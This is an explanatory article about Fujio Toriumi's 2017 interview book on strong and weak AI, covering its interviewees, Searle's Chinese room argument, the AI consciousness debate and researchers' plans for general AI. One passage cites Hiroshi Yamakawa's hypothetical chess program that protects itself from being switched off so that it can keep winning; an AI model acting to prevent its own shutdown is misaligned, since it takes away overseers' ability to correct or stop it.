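# Fujio Toriumi's interview book "Strong AI, Weak AI" (『強いAI・弱いAI』, 2017)

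## What is the book, who speaks in it, and how was it received?

Fujio Toriumi's *強いAI・弱いAI* (*Strong AI, Weak AI*) is a Japanese book of interviews about artificial intelligence. Toriumi, then an associate professor of engineering at the University of Tokyo, interviewed eight AI researchers and Yoshiharu Habu, a champion of shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The subtitle means roughly "the real picture of AI, from the researchers", and the National Diet Library, Japan's national library, lists the audience as general readers. Maruzen Publishing published the 259-page book in October 2017 at 1,800 yen before tax, and released an e-book on 20 November.

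Toriumi built the interviews around the distinction between strong and weak AI. In the book, strong AI means AI that has something like consciousness or a self. Weak AI behaves as if it were intelligent but has neither, and all AI in 2017 was weak. Hidefumi Yokota (2018) gives both definitions in a short review in *横田英史の書籍紹介コーナー*, his book column in a trade bulletin. His example of strong AI is Doraemon, the robot cat of the manga. Maruzen advertised the e-book with a one-line teaser based on the same distinction: the AI that beat a professional shogi player is "weak"?!

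### Toriumi and the boom around him

Toriumi was born in 1976, took his doctorate at the Tokyo Institute of Technology in 2004 and had held his Tokyo post since 2012. His fields were information engineering and computational social science, which studies social behavior with large data sets and simulations. His own AI project at the time concerned Werewolf, a party game in which a few players are secretly werewolves and the rest, the villagers, have to find them by talking. *Jinro-Chino* (Toriumi, Katagami and colleagues, 2016) describes their attempt to build programs that could play it. In a later English summary of the book, Toriumi explained that the game is hard for a machine because a player doesn't know who the others are, whereas both players in chess or Go see everything, and because a player has to work with a team and persuade people in conversation.

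Persuasion is the part of Werewolf that interested Toriumi most. Because any player may be lying, even one who tells the truth has to give the others a reason to believe it. He therefore thinks AI will have beaten people at Werewolf when they trust it while knowing that it could be lying. His *人狼知能と人* ("Werewolf AI and people"), an article published in a psychology magazine three months after the interview book, adds that such a program should also be fun to play with, since people play Werewolf as much for the company as to win. So he came to the interviews with a practical interest in how people judge a machine's behavior. He has since continued to address related questions. In Kim, Shishido and colleagues' round table *座談会「AIと法」* (2023), he discussed proposals for "information health", meaning a healthier online information environment.

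The book came out during what Japanese writers call the third AI boom. The philosopher Takayuki Suzuki (2023) dates the first boom from the Dartmouth conference of 1956, where the field got its name, and the third from about ten years before he was writing. In the preface to its white paper *AI白書 2017*, Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) wrote that earlier booms had passed without changing society much, though research continued. It attributed the new boom to far more powerful computers, to smartphones and sensors that made large amounts of data easy to collect, and to deep learning, a form of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. The chapter on technical trends (*技術動向*) in IPA's 2019 edition simply credited deep learning with setting off the boom.

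IPA complained in 2017 that some people thought AI could easily answer anything, while others rejected it because it would take their jobs, and it called for accessible books that explained the technology correctly. Such books were already being published. Aihara, Makino and colleagues (2017) published *Jinko-Chino ha koushite tsukurareru*, a 344-page book on how AI can be created, only a month before Toriumi's book came out. Talk of the singularity, a predicted point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and change becomes hard to foresee, added to the worry. Shumpei Kumon and a colleague (2016), in *AIをどう見るか*, described the singularity and the loss of intellectual work as the two fears that accompanied the high hopes for deep learning.

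Board games provided a concrete example for these hopes and fears. In 2016 Google's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world. Toriumi's magazine article compares games by a standard measure, game-tree complexity, which is roughly the number of ways a game can unfold: about 10^123 for chess, 10^226 for shogi and 10^360 for Go. No computer can work through a tree of that size, and many people had supposed that human intuition would keep its advantage in Go. Toriumi concluded from AlphaGo's win that humans had only ever understood a tiny part of the game and that the program had explored more of it. He saw no prospect of people winning again at games of this type, where nothing is hidden from the players.

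Shogi gave Japanese readers a more familiar example. In April and May 2017, newspapers reported that the holder of the Meijin title, one of the most prestigious in professional shogi, had lost to the program Ponanza. The professional Kazuki Kimura discussed the match conditions in *人工知能について思うこと*, a lecture he gave the following year. The organizers settled on five hours of thinking time, followed by one minute per move, because three hours seemed too short and six would tire a person out. Kimura thought this was enough for a human to play at full strength. *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an article in the Japanese government's magazine *We Are Tomodachi*, used Ponanza's victory to illustrate the idea that a singularity "is coming closer to reality".

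Ponanza's developer also seems to have found it hard to see the program as a mere tool. A review of his book in Bulletin JASA (2017) that November highlighted his remark that machine learning had made him sense something like intelligence in AI. By the definitions in "Strong AI, Weak AI", Ponanza is still weak AI, because winning at shogi is no evidence of a self. That distinction was useful for readers in 2017 who had just heard that the Meijin had lost, but it doesn't settle how anyone would recognize a self in an AI.

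### The nine chapters

The National Diet Library lists nine chapter titles for Toriumi's book, and the publisher's summary counts nine interviewees, so each chapter is presumably one interview. The library names speakers for the first three only. In translation the chapters are:

| Chapter | Title | Speaker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | In the palm of Turing's hand | Hitoshi Matsubara |
| 2 | Toward the next breakthrough | Seiji Yamada |
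| 3 | What weak AI can do before strong AI | Yutaka Matsuo |
| 4 | Artificial general intelligence and the true dialogue agent | unconfirmed |
| 5 | The day AI wants to play shogi | probably Yoshiharu Habu |
| 6 | From the brain and embodied knowledge to self-driving | unconfirmed |
| 7 | Whole-brain architecture: realizing artificial general intelligence | probably Hiroshi Yamakawa |
| 8 | Adult AI, child AI | unconfirmed |
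| 9 | What is strong AI? | unconfirmed |

Yokota's review names three more speakers, Habu, Yamakawa and Hideyuki Nakashima, but doesn't give their chapter numbers. The two entries marked "probably" are inferences from the chapter titles. The match is close for Yamakawa, because his January 2017 lecture, *全脳アーキテクチャ・アプローチ* (Yamakawa, 2017), describes chapter 7's subject in nearly the same words: building human-like artificial general intelligence (AI that can handle a wide range of tasks) by learning from the structure of the whole brain. The case for Habu is a little weaker, since he wasn't the only speaker with a history in shogi. If both guesses are right, chapters 4, 6, 8 and 9 belong to Nakashima and three researchers whom neither the library nor Yokota names.

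Matsubara, the other shogi specialist, was a professor at Future University Hakodate. He had led development on the computer side of an important early match, which he recounts in *プロ棋士対コンピュータ将棋*. In October 2010 his team's system, Akara 2010, beat Ichiyo Shimizu, who held one of the women's professional titles. Nakashima was honorary president of the same university. According to the biography in his 2016 lecture on the history of AI, *AIの歴史概観*, he was also a project professor at the University of Tokyo, in a donation-funded program to teach advanced AI.

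Matsuo was closer still to the interviewer, as an associate professor in the same graduate school of engineering. He was already commenting publicly on AI. In 2015 the policy institute NIRA included him among the five experts in *人工知能の近未来* (Arai, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2015). His contribution was headlined with the claim that Japan, too, could win in the race to develop AI. Yamakawa worked at the AI laboratory of Dwango, the internet company that hosted the match the Meijin lost, and represented a nonprofit that promotes the whole-brain approach. Yokota also mentions past and present presidents of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence without naming them, most likely meaning Matsubara and Yamada.

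Habu is the only outsider in the book, a role he was used to by 2017. In *Society 5.0の鍵を握るAIと人の関係* (Anzai, Habu and colleagues, 2017), published by the business federation Keidanren in the same month as the book, he discussed people and AI with a cognitive scientist and the chairman of Mitsubishi Electric. Keidanren introduced him as the leading figure in shogi and as someone who had played against shogi AI himself. That background qualifies him to talk about what it is like when a machine overtakes a human skill, but it doesn't make him an authority on consciousness.

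Chapter 5 has the most suggestive title of the nine because it implies that a shogi program wants to play, when in fact it plays because people run it. In his magazine article, Toriumi began to ask since when humans had wanted to fight computers, then corrected himself by noting that computers don't want to fight anyone and that humans had to build the machine that answers their challenge. He may not have raised this with Habu, but it was evidently on his mind within months of the interviews.

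Some of the interviewees' names are still unconfirmed, so we can't say whether Toriumi left out any particular AI researcher. But if Yokota's count of eight AI researchers and one shogi player is right, nobody was interviewed as an economist, a lawyer or a sociologist, although Toriumi's questions concern all of their subjects. Others chose differently. NIRA's five experts in 2015 included Noriko Arai, who wrote about robots replacing white-collar workers, and Osamu Sakura, the head of an interdisciplinary school of information studies. In *Watashi-tachi wa AI o Shinrai dekiruka* (Osawa, Kawazoe and colleagues, 2022), two interviewers spoke to a sociologist, a linguist and a developer of game AI about whether people can trust AI. Toriumi's choice makes sense for a book that promises the researchers' picture, but when his speakers discuss employment or regulation, they are mostly outside the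 field they were invited for.

### Reception

Yokota's April 2018 review is the only signed one that has come to light, which doesn't show that the book was either influential or neglected. He was an informed general reader writing for working engineers, in the bulletin of an association of companies that make embedded systems, the computers inside cars and appliances. He had trained as an electrical engineer, worked at Kawasaki Heavy Industries and then spent decades at the publisher Nikkei BP, where he edited *Nikkei Computer*.

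The review is short, one of four on the page, and praises the book in a single sentence. Yokota thought that Toriumi had aimed well at what readers want to know, such as whether a singularity is possible, where AI research is heading, and self-driving cars. He singled out three questions that Toriumi asked the researchers: whether research on weak AI will eventually produce strong AI, how anyone could bring strong AI about, and whether it would threaten people. Yokota reports none of the answers and doesn't say whether the speakers agreed. His review is good evidence of what the book is about and what an engineer liked in it, but it doesn't help in judging the book's arguments.

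The publisher's summary is warmer. It calls the nine speakers "top runners" of AI research, though the term fits Habu only loosely, and describes the distinction between strong and weak AI as a good way into the subject. Public libraries from Sapporo to Fukushima hold copies.

Ford, Matsuo and Mizuhara's *人工知能のアーキテクトたち* (2020), which O'Reilly Japan published that August, is a larger interview book than Toriumi's. It is the Japanese edition of a collection by Martin Ford, a writer on technology and jobs. The book has 680 pages and interviews with 23 people, among them Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Demis Hassabis and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Like Toriumi, Ford asked about human-level AI and employment, and he also asked about China and a universal basic income. His speakers are more numerous and better known, but both books give each speaker 29 or 30 pages on average, so Ford's has no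 obvious advantage in depth.

Both books show what each speaker was willing to say in public at the time. In each, one interviewer put similar questions to everybody, so readers can also see where the speakers disagree. Neither book shows what AI researchers in general believed, because the interviewer picked the speakers, and nine people (or 23) chosen that way are not a representative sample. A speaker's eminence also doesn't make a forecast reliable, since someone who knows better than anyone how a learning algorithm works may have no special insight into when a machine will become conscious, if one ever does.

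Ford came to AI as a writer from outside the laboratories, whereas Toriumi was interviewing colleagues. That should have let Toriumi follow a technical answer further than most journalists could, but people in the same field also share assumptions that none of them thinks to question. Toriumi interviewed Matsuo in 2017, and three years later O'Reilly Japan credited Matsuo alongside Ford on the Japanese edition of Ford's book.

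## What do "strong AI" and "weak AI" mean?

Maruzen's teaser for the e-book relies on the double meaning of "strong" and "weak." In the book, these words have nothing to do with how well a program plays. But shogi players call a good player strong, in Japanese as in English, so it sounds absurd to call a program that beat a professional weak.

Ponanza, the program that beat the Meijin in 2017, is an example of weak AI. It looks ahead through possible moves, scores the positions they lead to and picks the most promising. After its developer introduced machine learning, it improved so quickly that the pace unsettled even him, according to Bulletin JASA. But Ponanza can play this way without knowing that it is playing a game, enjoying winning or having any sense of itself, so a version that won more games would still be weak AI.

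Toriumi took the two terms from an older debate. The American philosopher John Searle introduced them in 1980 and meant something different by them than Toriumi does.

### Searle and the Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, used the terms for two claims about computers and the mind. Weak AI is the claim that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, for instance because a researcher can write a hypothesis as a program and test it. Searle did not object to this claim. Strong AI is the claim that a computer with the right program literally has a mind, and that the program explains how people think.

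His main example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, is served one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. If you ask people whether he ate it, they will say no, although the story never mentions it. Schank's program could give the same answer because it had a "script", a stock of information about what usually happens in restaurants. Supporters of strong AI held that the program understood the story.

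Searle imagined doing the program's job himself. He knows no Chinese and sits in a locked room, where people give him three batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English for matching the symbols by shape alone and choosing which ones to send back. Unknown to him, the batches are a restaurant script, a story about a hamburger and some questions about the story, and the symbols he sends back are the answers. Eventually he gets so good at this that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't know what the story is about.

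The entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Chinese Room Argument*, reduces the reasoning to three steps. In simpler words:

1. If strong AI is true, some program would give an understanding of Chinese to anything that ran it.
2. Searle could run that program and still not understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

Searle concluded only that running a program is not enough for thought. The rules in the room deal only with the shapes of symbols, and he argued that meaning never comes from shapes alone. He still thought that machines can think, since he counted the brain as a machine, and he allowed that an artifact could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain.

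The most common objection to Searle's argument, the systems reply, is that the man in the room is only one part, like a computer's processor, and the whole system of man, rulebook and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rules and the symbols, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, Searle argued, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

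Many philosophers find this answer unconvincing. The Stanford entry describes an argument by David Cole and Ned Block that the result would resemble two persons in one head, only one of whom knows Chinese. Cole also pointed out that if someone asked in Chinese "How tall are you?", the reply wouldn't be Searle's own answer. In his essay *強いAI* ("Strong AI"), the Japanese philosopher Yukihiro Nobuhara similarly argues that someone who memorizes the whole system also has to reproduce his old job in his head, as a sort of miniature clerk. The clerk plainly understands nothing, but it isn't obvious that the whole man doesn't. Searle's best response is that the only reason to suspect a hidden Chinese speaker is the quality of the answers, and whether good answers prove understanding is the point in dispute. So the thought experiment shows that whoever follows the program needn't understand Chinese,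 but it doesn't rule out that something else does.

Supporters of the robot reply concede more to Searle. They accept that a computer shut in a room can't know what a hamburger is, but suggest that perhaps it could learn if we put it in a robot with a camera and arms. Searle noted that this already gives up the claim that handling symbols is enough for understanding. Then he imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the arms, but he doesn't know that and sees only more Chinese. This argument works only if Searle's failure to understand means that the robot doesn't understand either, so it depends on his answer to the systems reply.

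Nobuhara also takes up Searle's view that simulated understanding is no more real than a simulated typhoon. He replies that a simulated typhoon gets nobody wet, but people can read and use a simulated answer like any other. He concludes that the answer is real, and so is the understanding behind it. He is convincing about the answer but not about the understanding, because a real answer can come from something that understands nothing. For example, a program could give good answers just by looking them up in an impossibly large table of every conversation people might have.

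But Nobuhara doubted that a computer could give good answers just by handling symbols. People also draw on mental images and emotions, so he thought a machine would need a detailed simulation of the human brain and body. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have since learned to write essays and pass difficult exams without such a simulation. Philosophers still disagree about whether these models understand anything.

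### What the book changes

Searle uses "strong AI" and "weak AI" for claims about programs, while Toriumi's book uses them for kinds of machine. In the book's sense, it makes sense to say that no strong AI existed in 2017. In Searle's sense, strong AI already existed in 1980 as a claim that researchers such as Allen Newell defended. Ponanza is a poor example of weak AI in Searle's sense because its purpose was to win at shogi, not to help anyone study the mind.

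The difference matters for Toriumi's question of how strong AI might come about, because someone who accepts the Chinese room argument can still expect a conscious machine, as long as something besides its program makes it conscious. Searle's original 1980 argument was about understanding. He later restated its conclusion in terms of consciousness, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the original argument doesn't directly support the restated version. A program might understand Chinese without being conscious, and a robot might understand no language but still be as conscious as a dog.

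People also confuse strong AI with artificial general intelligence. General and narrow describe the range of tasks an AI can handle, which is a separate matter from whether it has a self. Dentsu's *A→I Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a panel discussion organized by the advertising company, used a chart that combined the two distinctions. With examples added, it looks like this:

| | Narrow | General |
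|---|---|---|
| **Weak** | Ponanza, which only plays shogi | Empty in 2016; large language models now come closest, if they aren't conscious |
| **Strong** | No known example; it would be something like a shogi program that wants to play but can do nothing else | No known example; Doraemon in fiction |

The panel's moderator remarked that only weak, narrow AI was said to exist at the time, and asked whether an AI could have a mind but only one skill, or many skills but no mind. Hiroshi Yamakawa, a panelist and one of Toriumi's interviewees, mostly answered the part about skills. He said a Go program can only play Go, while a professional Go player can also shop and clean. He thought mind and consciousness were difficult to set as research goals and emotion was more realistic. Even without a mind, he said, an AI could express emotions in a way that made it seem human. It is unknown whether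 he told Toriumi the same.

People mix up the two distinctions partly because many writers use "strong AI" as another name for artificial general intelligence. Another reason is that generality and consciousness went together in the examples people knew in 2017. The only known general intelligence was human and conscious, while AI was narrow and, as far as anyone could tell, unconscious.

### Toriumi's 2018 lecture

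In 2018 Toriumi lectured on strong and weak AI in a University of Tokyo course on technology and society. Maeda and Mizukami's *Lecture Report* (2018) summarizes the lecture in English. Its editors were teaching assistants who drew on students' summaries, so the wording may not be Toriumi's. According to the report, strong AI has "consciousness" and can think like a human being, though "at a level where humans cannot be involved", a phrase the editors don't explain. Weak AI, according to the report, merely replaces human work.

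These definitions are looser than the ones Yokota took from the book. Thinking like a human is partly a matter of ability, so it brings general intelligence back into the definition of strong AI. Replacing human work doesn't separate the two kinds either, because a conscious robot could also take someone's job. Toriumi may have simplified the definitions for an audience that included many public policy students, or the student who wrote the summary may have done so.

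Toriumi also discussed two obstacles to strong AI, which appear in the English account only as A and B. A is the difficulty of making a robot that reasons as much as it needs to, which corresponds to the frame problem. B is the difficulty of making AI recognize things as what they are, such as an apple as an apple, which corresponds to the symbol grounding problem. Two classes later, another lecturer on the course, Yasuo Kuniyoshi, said that the frame problem was unsolved, as was a "symbol crowding" problem, which is probably a mistranslation of symbol grounding.

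A student handout from the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (2018) explains the frame problem with a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A robot has to fetch a valuable battery from a place where a bomb is about to go off. It brings the battery out, but the bomb is sitting on top, and both blow up. The designers build another robot that considers the side effects of its actions. It is still working out whether moving the bomb will bring down the ceiling or change the color of the walls when the bomb explodes. Their last robot is supposed to consider only what is relevant, but it runs out of time sorting every conceivable fact into relevant and irrelevant. Telling a robot to ignore irrelevant things doesn't help unless it can tell what is irrelevant without first checking everything.

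The symbol grounding problem is closer to Searle's argument. A program can store the fact that an apple is a fruit that grows on trees, but "fruit" and "tree" are just more symbols to it, as "hamburger" was to the man in the room. The robot reply is one attempt to solve this by connecting some of the symbols to things a camera can record.

Neither problem is directly about consciousness, though. A robot that saved the battery in time and recognized every apple would be far more capable, but it would still be weak AI unless it also had a self. It makes good sense to see both problems as obstacles to general AI. They are obstacles to strong AI only if we assume that a machine can't be conscious until it copes with the world roughly as people do. If Toriumi thought so, his reasons don't appear in the account.

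### Is it enough to act conscious?

After Toriumi's lecture, a graduate student, T.N., suggested that because we can't confirm whether an AI is conscious, making it behave "like" it is conscious is enough for strong AI. T.N. added that people would need a better motive than entertainment to build one. Another student, H.K., replied that they already had several, including curiosity about other minds and the wish to hand over mental work. H.K. was more worried that such an AI might think very differently from people, which would make it hard to give it suitable values. Neither Maeda and Mizukami nor H.K. questioned T.N.'s premise.

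The argument doesn't work as it stands. If nobody can confirm that an AI is conscious, we may be wrong about which AIs are conscious, but it doesn't follow that acting conscious makes an AI conscious. T.N.'s proposal would also remove the book's distinction between having a self and only seeming to have one.

T.N. could have made a better case by pointing out that we judge other people by their behavior too. Searle replied to this objection that the issue is what we attribute to other people, not how we know they have it. That is fair, but it doesn't help anyone who has to decide about a particular machine. His discussion of robots is more useful. He agreed that if a robot behaved just like a person and we knew nothing else about it, we would find it irresistible to credit it with a mind. But if we discovered that a formal program accounted for everything it did, he thought, we would lose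 our reason to credit it with one.

*AI and Consciousness* (2026) points out that developers explicitly train chatbots to mimic what people say, including about their own experiences. Role-play is therefore enough to explain a chatbot's claim to be conscious, and the claim by itself proves little either way, as in Werewolf.

### The debate in 2026

Because talk is weak evidence of consciousness, some researchers look at how AI systems work and check them for features that theories associate with it. Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, combined a range of leading theories in one probabilistic model. They found that the evidence weighed against the language models of 2024 being conscious, though not decisively, and much more strongly against simpler AI systems. Their median estimate of the probability that the language models were conscious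 was about 8 percent, down from a starting assumption of about 17 percent, according to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026).

That paper also shows how much such estimates depend on theory. It takes an imagined optimist's assessment of language models and changes only the weight given to different levels of description, meaning how coarse or fine a view of a system matters for consciousness. This lowers the probability that the models are conscious from 79 percent to 10 percent. Searle and his critics had a similar disagreement. He thought the brain's physical workings were essential, while many of them thought the right organization was enough, whatever the system was made of.

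Well-known thinkers disagree about whether AI can be conscious. The biologist Richard Dawkins suggested in May that the chatbot Claude may be conscious, as ScienceAlert's *Is AI Conscious?* (2026) reported. The philosopher Thomas Nagel dismisses the possibility of conscious chatbots, according to Sandle's *Is artificial intelligence conscious?* (2026). Specialists have mostly doubted that existing systems are conscious, but they are much less sure about later ones. In a survey of AI researchers cited in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), the median respondent put the chance that AI with subjective experience existed in 2024 at 1 percent, rising to 25 percent by 2034 and 70 percent by 2100.

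The book's claim that all existing AI is weak was therefore reasonable in 2017, and most specialists would probably still have agreed in 2024. But the claim is getting harder to make with confidence. *From cacophony to hierarchy* argues that as AI systems become more general, they show more of the features that some theories count as signs of consciousness. Generality is different from consciousness, but progress toward more general AI can change the evidence about whether AI is conscious.

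## How did the interviewees think general or strong AI might be built?

Toriumi asked whether research on weak AI would eventually produce strong AI and, if not, how anyone could build it. Only the book records his interviewees' answers, but three of them, Hitoshi Matsubara, Yutaka Matsuo and Hiroshi Yamakawa, explained to other audiences between 2015 and 2017 how they expected AI to develop. They talked mostly about making AI more capable and more general, and said very little about making it conscious. Yamakawa explicitly separated the two goals in his January 2017 lecture, where he introduced artificial general intelligence and added in brackets that it was "not strong AI".

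### Matsubara and the moving target

Matsubara's chapter, the first, is titled "In the palm of Turing's hand". The title presumably alludes to the Monkey King, who flies to the end of the world and finds that he never left the Buddha's palm. If so, it means that AI researchers are still working within ideas Alan Turing had around 1950.

In a February 2017 talk called *人工知能は世の中をどう変えるのか* ("How will AI change the world?"), Matsubara noted that AI has no clear definition and wondered whether defining intelligence might be the goal of the field. He said the field has an engineering purpose, to build things with human-like intelligence, and a scientific one, to study intelligence with computers. He personally wanted to build Astro Boy, the robot hero of Osamu Tezuka's manga. Astro Boy has feelings and a will of his own, so he would be strong AI in the book's sense.

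Matsubara thought that, in practice, AI research means getting machines to do things that people can do and machines can't yet. Once a machine can do something, people stop calling it AI. His example was the software that turns phonetic typing into the right Japanese characters, which used to be an AI problem and is now just part of typing. He added that AI researchers are therefore always working on things they can't do yet. This helps explain why no program ever seems to be "real" AI, but it leaves open whether those programs lack anything.

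Matsubara didn't think a machine had to work like a person to match one. In his account of the Akara match, written several years before the book, he used the common AI comparison that birds and airplanes both fly, but on different principles. His evidence was computer chess. Early programs imitated human players by using chess knowledge to pick out a few promising moves, but the knowledge was incomplete, so they often threw away the best one. In the 1970s developers had faster computers and let their programs examine every legal move instead. The programs then improved steadily until IBM's Deep Blue, which could examine 200 million moves a second, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

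The comparison works well for abilities. We can see that an airplane flies, so nobody cares that it doesn't flap its wings. Consciousness is harder because we can't observe it in the same way. If Searle is right, it also matters how the machine works, not just what it does.

Matsubara also rejected the idea that a program trained on human games can never go beyond them. In a talk in May 2015, he pointed out that the program GPS Shogi had beaten a professional with a new move in 2013, and that the Meijin had copied another new move from Ponanza in a title game the same year. Since the programs had little left to learn from weaker human players, developers were starting to train them on games between computers. These games could supply many positions that people rarely reach, such as those where a king has escaped into the enemy camp.

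Matsubara had less success outside games. From 2012 his group tried to get a computer to write very short stories in the style of the science fiction author Shinichi Hoshi. One entry got through the first round of a literary prize, but people had supplied nearly all the plot, and Matsubara put the computer's share of the work at 20 percent. He still thought computers would overtake people. In the 2017 talk he was sure of this direction, but he said that both the date and the meaning of "ability" here were unclear.

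### Matsuo and machines with eyes

Matsuo's chapter is called "What weak AI can do before strong AI", which was also the theme of much of what he said in public. In November 2016 he gave a lecture to a business audience in Tokyo, *加速する人工知能の進化と産業・社会への影響* ("The accelerating evolution of AI and its impact on industry and society"). He thought people expected too much of AI as a whole, since most of it was old technology that had improved gradually. In the 1970s, for example, Stanford's MYCIN program used about 500 rules to diagnose disease from blood tests, and was already more accurate than trainee doctors. It never came into general use because doctors also consider how a patient looks, their medical history and their job.

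Deep learning was the exception, and Matsuo thought expectations for it could hardly be too high. He explained why with the example of teaching a computer to tell apart pictures of cats, dogs and wolves. A person might give it the rule that an animal with round eyes is a cat, and that one with narrow eyes is a dog if its ears droop and a wolf if they're pointed. Rules like this always have exceptions, such as a dog with pointed ears. Image recognition barely improved as long as people had to choose the features. A deep learning system finds them itself. Given enough pictures, its first layers learn lines and dots, and later ones learn something like a cat's face.

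In the two years before 2012, the best systems made errors on 26 or 27 percent of pictures in a standard test of image recognition. A deep learning team then cut the error rate to 16 percent. By the month of Matsuo's lecture it was 3.1 percent, compared with 5.1 percent for a person.

Matsuo described this as the birth of eyes. A camera is only a retina, he said, and deep learning had added the visual cortex, the part of the brain that interprets the retina's signals. He borrowed the comparison from the zoologist Andrew Parker, who argues that eyes caused the Cambrian explosion, when a huge variety of animals appeared in a short period more than 500 million years ago. Once predators could see, their prey had to hide or flee, and both sides evolved new ways of living. Matsuo expected machines to diversify in the same way. All of these machines could be weak AI, since a robot needs sight to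 pick ripe tomatoes but doesn't need a self.

After recognition, he expected machines to master movement and then language, all by about 2030 and in roughly the order that babies do. He expected them to learn movement through reinforcement learning, in which a program repeats whatever earned it a reward. DeepMind had built a program that learned the video game Breakout from the screen and the score alone, and could learn other games too. It beat the best human scores on about half of roughly 60 games, but not on those that needed memory or thought.

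Language was the hardest step. Matsuo said that the translation software of 2016 understood nothing, because it only calculated which Japanese sentence most likely matched an English one. He proposed testing a machine's understanding by whether it could turn a sentence into a picture and a picture into a sentence. Early programs could already draw a stop sign flying through a blue sky. He expected translation based on this kind of understanding to take another 10 to 15 years.

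Matsuo came closest to saying whether any of this would lead to strong AI when he distinguished intelligence from life. He said intelligence is the ability to solve a problem once somebody has set a goal, whereas living things have goals of their own, such as surviving, having offspring and helping their companions. He thought an AI couldn't start having such desires just because its intelligence had passed a certain level. So if having a self includes wanting things for oneself, improving weak AI won't by itself produce strong AI.

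Matsuo didn't rule out such an AI. In the same lecture he defended the old hypothesis that the brain processes information and that a computer can therefore do whatever the brain does. His argument also leaves out goals that an AI adopts as a means to another goal. In an August 2015 interview in Dentsu-ho, *When artificial intelligence surpasses humanity, what will happen?*, Yamakawa gave the example of a chess program that protects itself because it can't win while switched off. This behavior would look a lot like a survival instinct, but it wouldn't show that the program had a self.

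### Yamakawa and the whole brain

Yamakawa had the most detailed plan for building general AI. He began discussing it in 2013 with Matsuo and another researcher, and it is almost certainly the subject of chapter 7. His central hypothesis was that the brain consists of learning machines, each with a well-defined function, connected in a particular way. If engineers build artificial versions and connect them similarly, they should get a general intelligence at least as capable as a person. His 2017 lecture describes roughly these steps:

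1. Use maps of the brain's wiring to divide it into modules, such as the neocortex, the hippocampus, the cerebellum and the amygdala.
2. Model each module with machine learning. The neocortex had been the main obstacle, and Yamakawa thought deep learning now provided a model of it.
3. Connect the modules on the pattern of the brain. His group was developing software for this.
4. Let the whole system learn, for instance in a simulated world. One of the group's simulators was meant to cover the 1,000 days in which an AI would grow to the age of three.

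Yamakawa wanted to start with as rough a model of the brain as possible and add detail only where it was needed. This is much less ambitious than simulating every neuron.

He thought general AI needed such a plan because of a shortage of data. Deep learning could match people at a single task if it had enough examples, but the more tasks an AI has to handle, the fewer examples it will have for some of them. One solution, which Yamakawa called "big switch" AI, is to combine many narrow programs and switch between them. Each program gets better with practice, but nothing it learns helps the others. He wanted an AI with layers of knowledge, from common sense down to the details of a task, so that it could cope with a new field as a quick learner does.

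Building general AI would mean combining many modules. Engineers could not try every possible combination, but the brain is one that works. Yamakawa also found it encouraging that the neocortex learns language, music, mathematics and movement with a fairly uniform structure.

Yamakawa himself raised the obvious objection that following the brain could hold engineers back. He answered that the brain would guide them in putting a large system together. That is a sensible reason to look to the brain for ideas, but it doesn't show that copying the brain is the quickest way to general AI, and the history of computer chess is a good reason to doubt it. Yamakawa called his approach only a candidate for the fastest route. He told Dentsu-ho that if it succeeded, the first human-level general AI should resemble the human brain, although any AI that this first one went on to design might not.

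Yamakawa's hypothesis is only about ability, and none of the steps is meant to produce consciousness. Someone who thinks consciousness comes from the way the brain is organized might expect it to appear anyway.

### Data, brains and bodies

Matsuo and Yamakawa were too close to be cast as rival champions of data and the brain. Both thought deep learning had changed everything, and Matsuo was deputy head of Yamakawa's nonprofit. They differed in emphasis, with Matsuo mostly talking about what companies could do with deep learning right away and Yamakawa asking what it still lacked. Matsubara had the least reason of the three to copy the brain.

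Chuma, Imai and Kurokawa (2017) drew the contrast more sharply in *人的資本/Human Intelligenceと脳模倣型人工知能/Neuromorphic AI*, a paper for a government-backed economics institute that came out a month after Toriumi's book. They distinguished AI based on big data, which was practical and fashionable, from AI that imitates the brain. The second kind had hardly reached practical use, but they reported that it was expected to become the main kind of AI in the longer run. Yamakawa's plan falls somewhere between the two, since it takes its layout from the brain but its modules learn from data.

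Matsuo and Yamakawa both used the terms "adult AI" and "child AI", which also form the title of Chapter 8. Child AI does what small children can do, such as recognizing things and stacking blocks. Nobody can explain exactly how children do this, so a machine has to learn it. Adult AI does what people understand well enough to program, such as logical reasoning or diagnosis by rules. For decades adult AI was easier to build, which AI researchers call Moravec's paradox. Matsuo thought the third AI boom was essentially about overcoming this paradox. Yamakawa expected nearly all the basic parts of general AI to be available sometime in the 2020s, after which researchers would have to combine the child's intelligence with the adult's.

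They also thought AI had to know the world through something besides words. Yamakawa compared the language software of his day to a dictionary that explains words only with other words, which is the symbol grounding problem again. He thought people get meaning from their bodies and senses. He gave the example of a stranded robot vacuum cleaner to show why robots need a child's physical common sense. But he was happy to train AI in a simulated world, so its body didn't have to be physical. Matsuo's test of understanding needs only pictures, and Matsubara's shogi programs had no body.

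Chapter 6, on the brain and "embodied knowledge", may include a speaker who thought a body was essential, but nobody has identified that speaker or the one who discussed dialogue agents in chapter 4. Seiji Yamada's title, "Toward the next breakthrough", implies that he didn't consider deep learning enough, but what he thought was missing is unknown. Hideyuki Nakashima's views on general AI are also unknown. He chaired the committee behind the Akara match, with Matsubara as his deputy, but that doesn't show how he thought general AI might be built.

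### How their expectations look in 2026

The most general AI systems of 2026 grew out of large language models, which learn mainly by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text. The same model can translate a letter, write a program and explain a joke. These systems use artificial neurons, an idea that came from the brain, but their designers didn't model individual brain regions, such as the hippocampus and the amygdala, and connect them.

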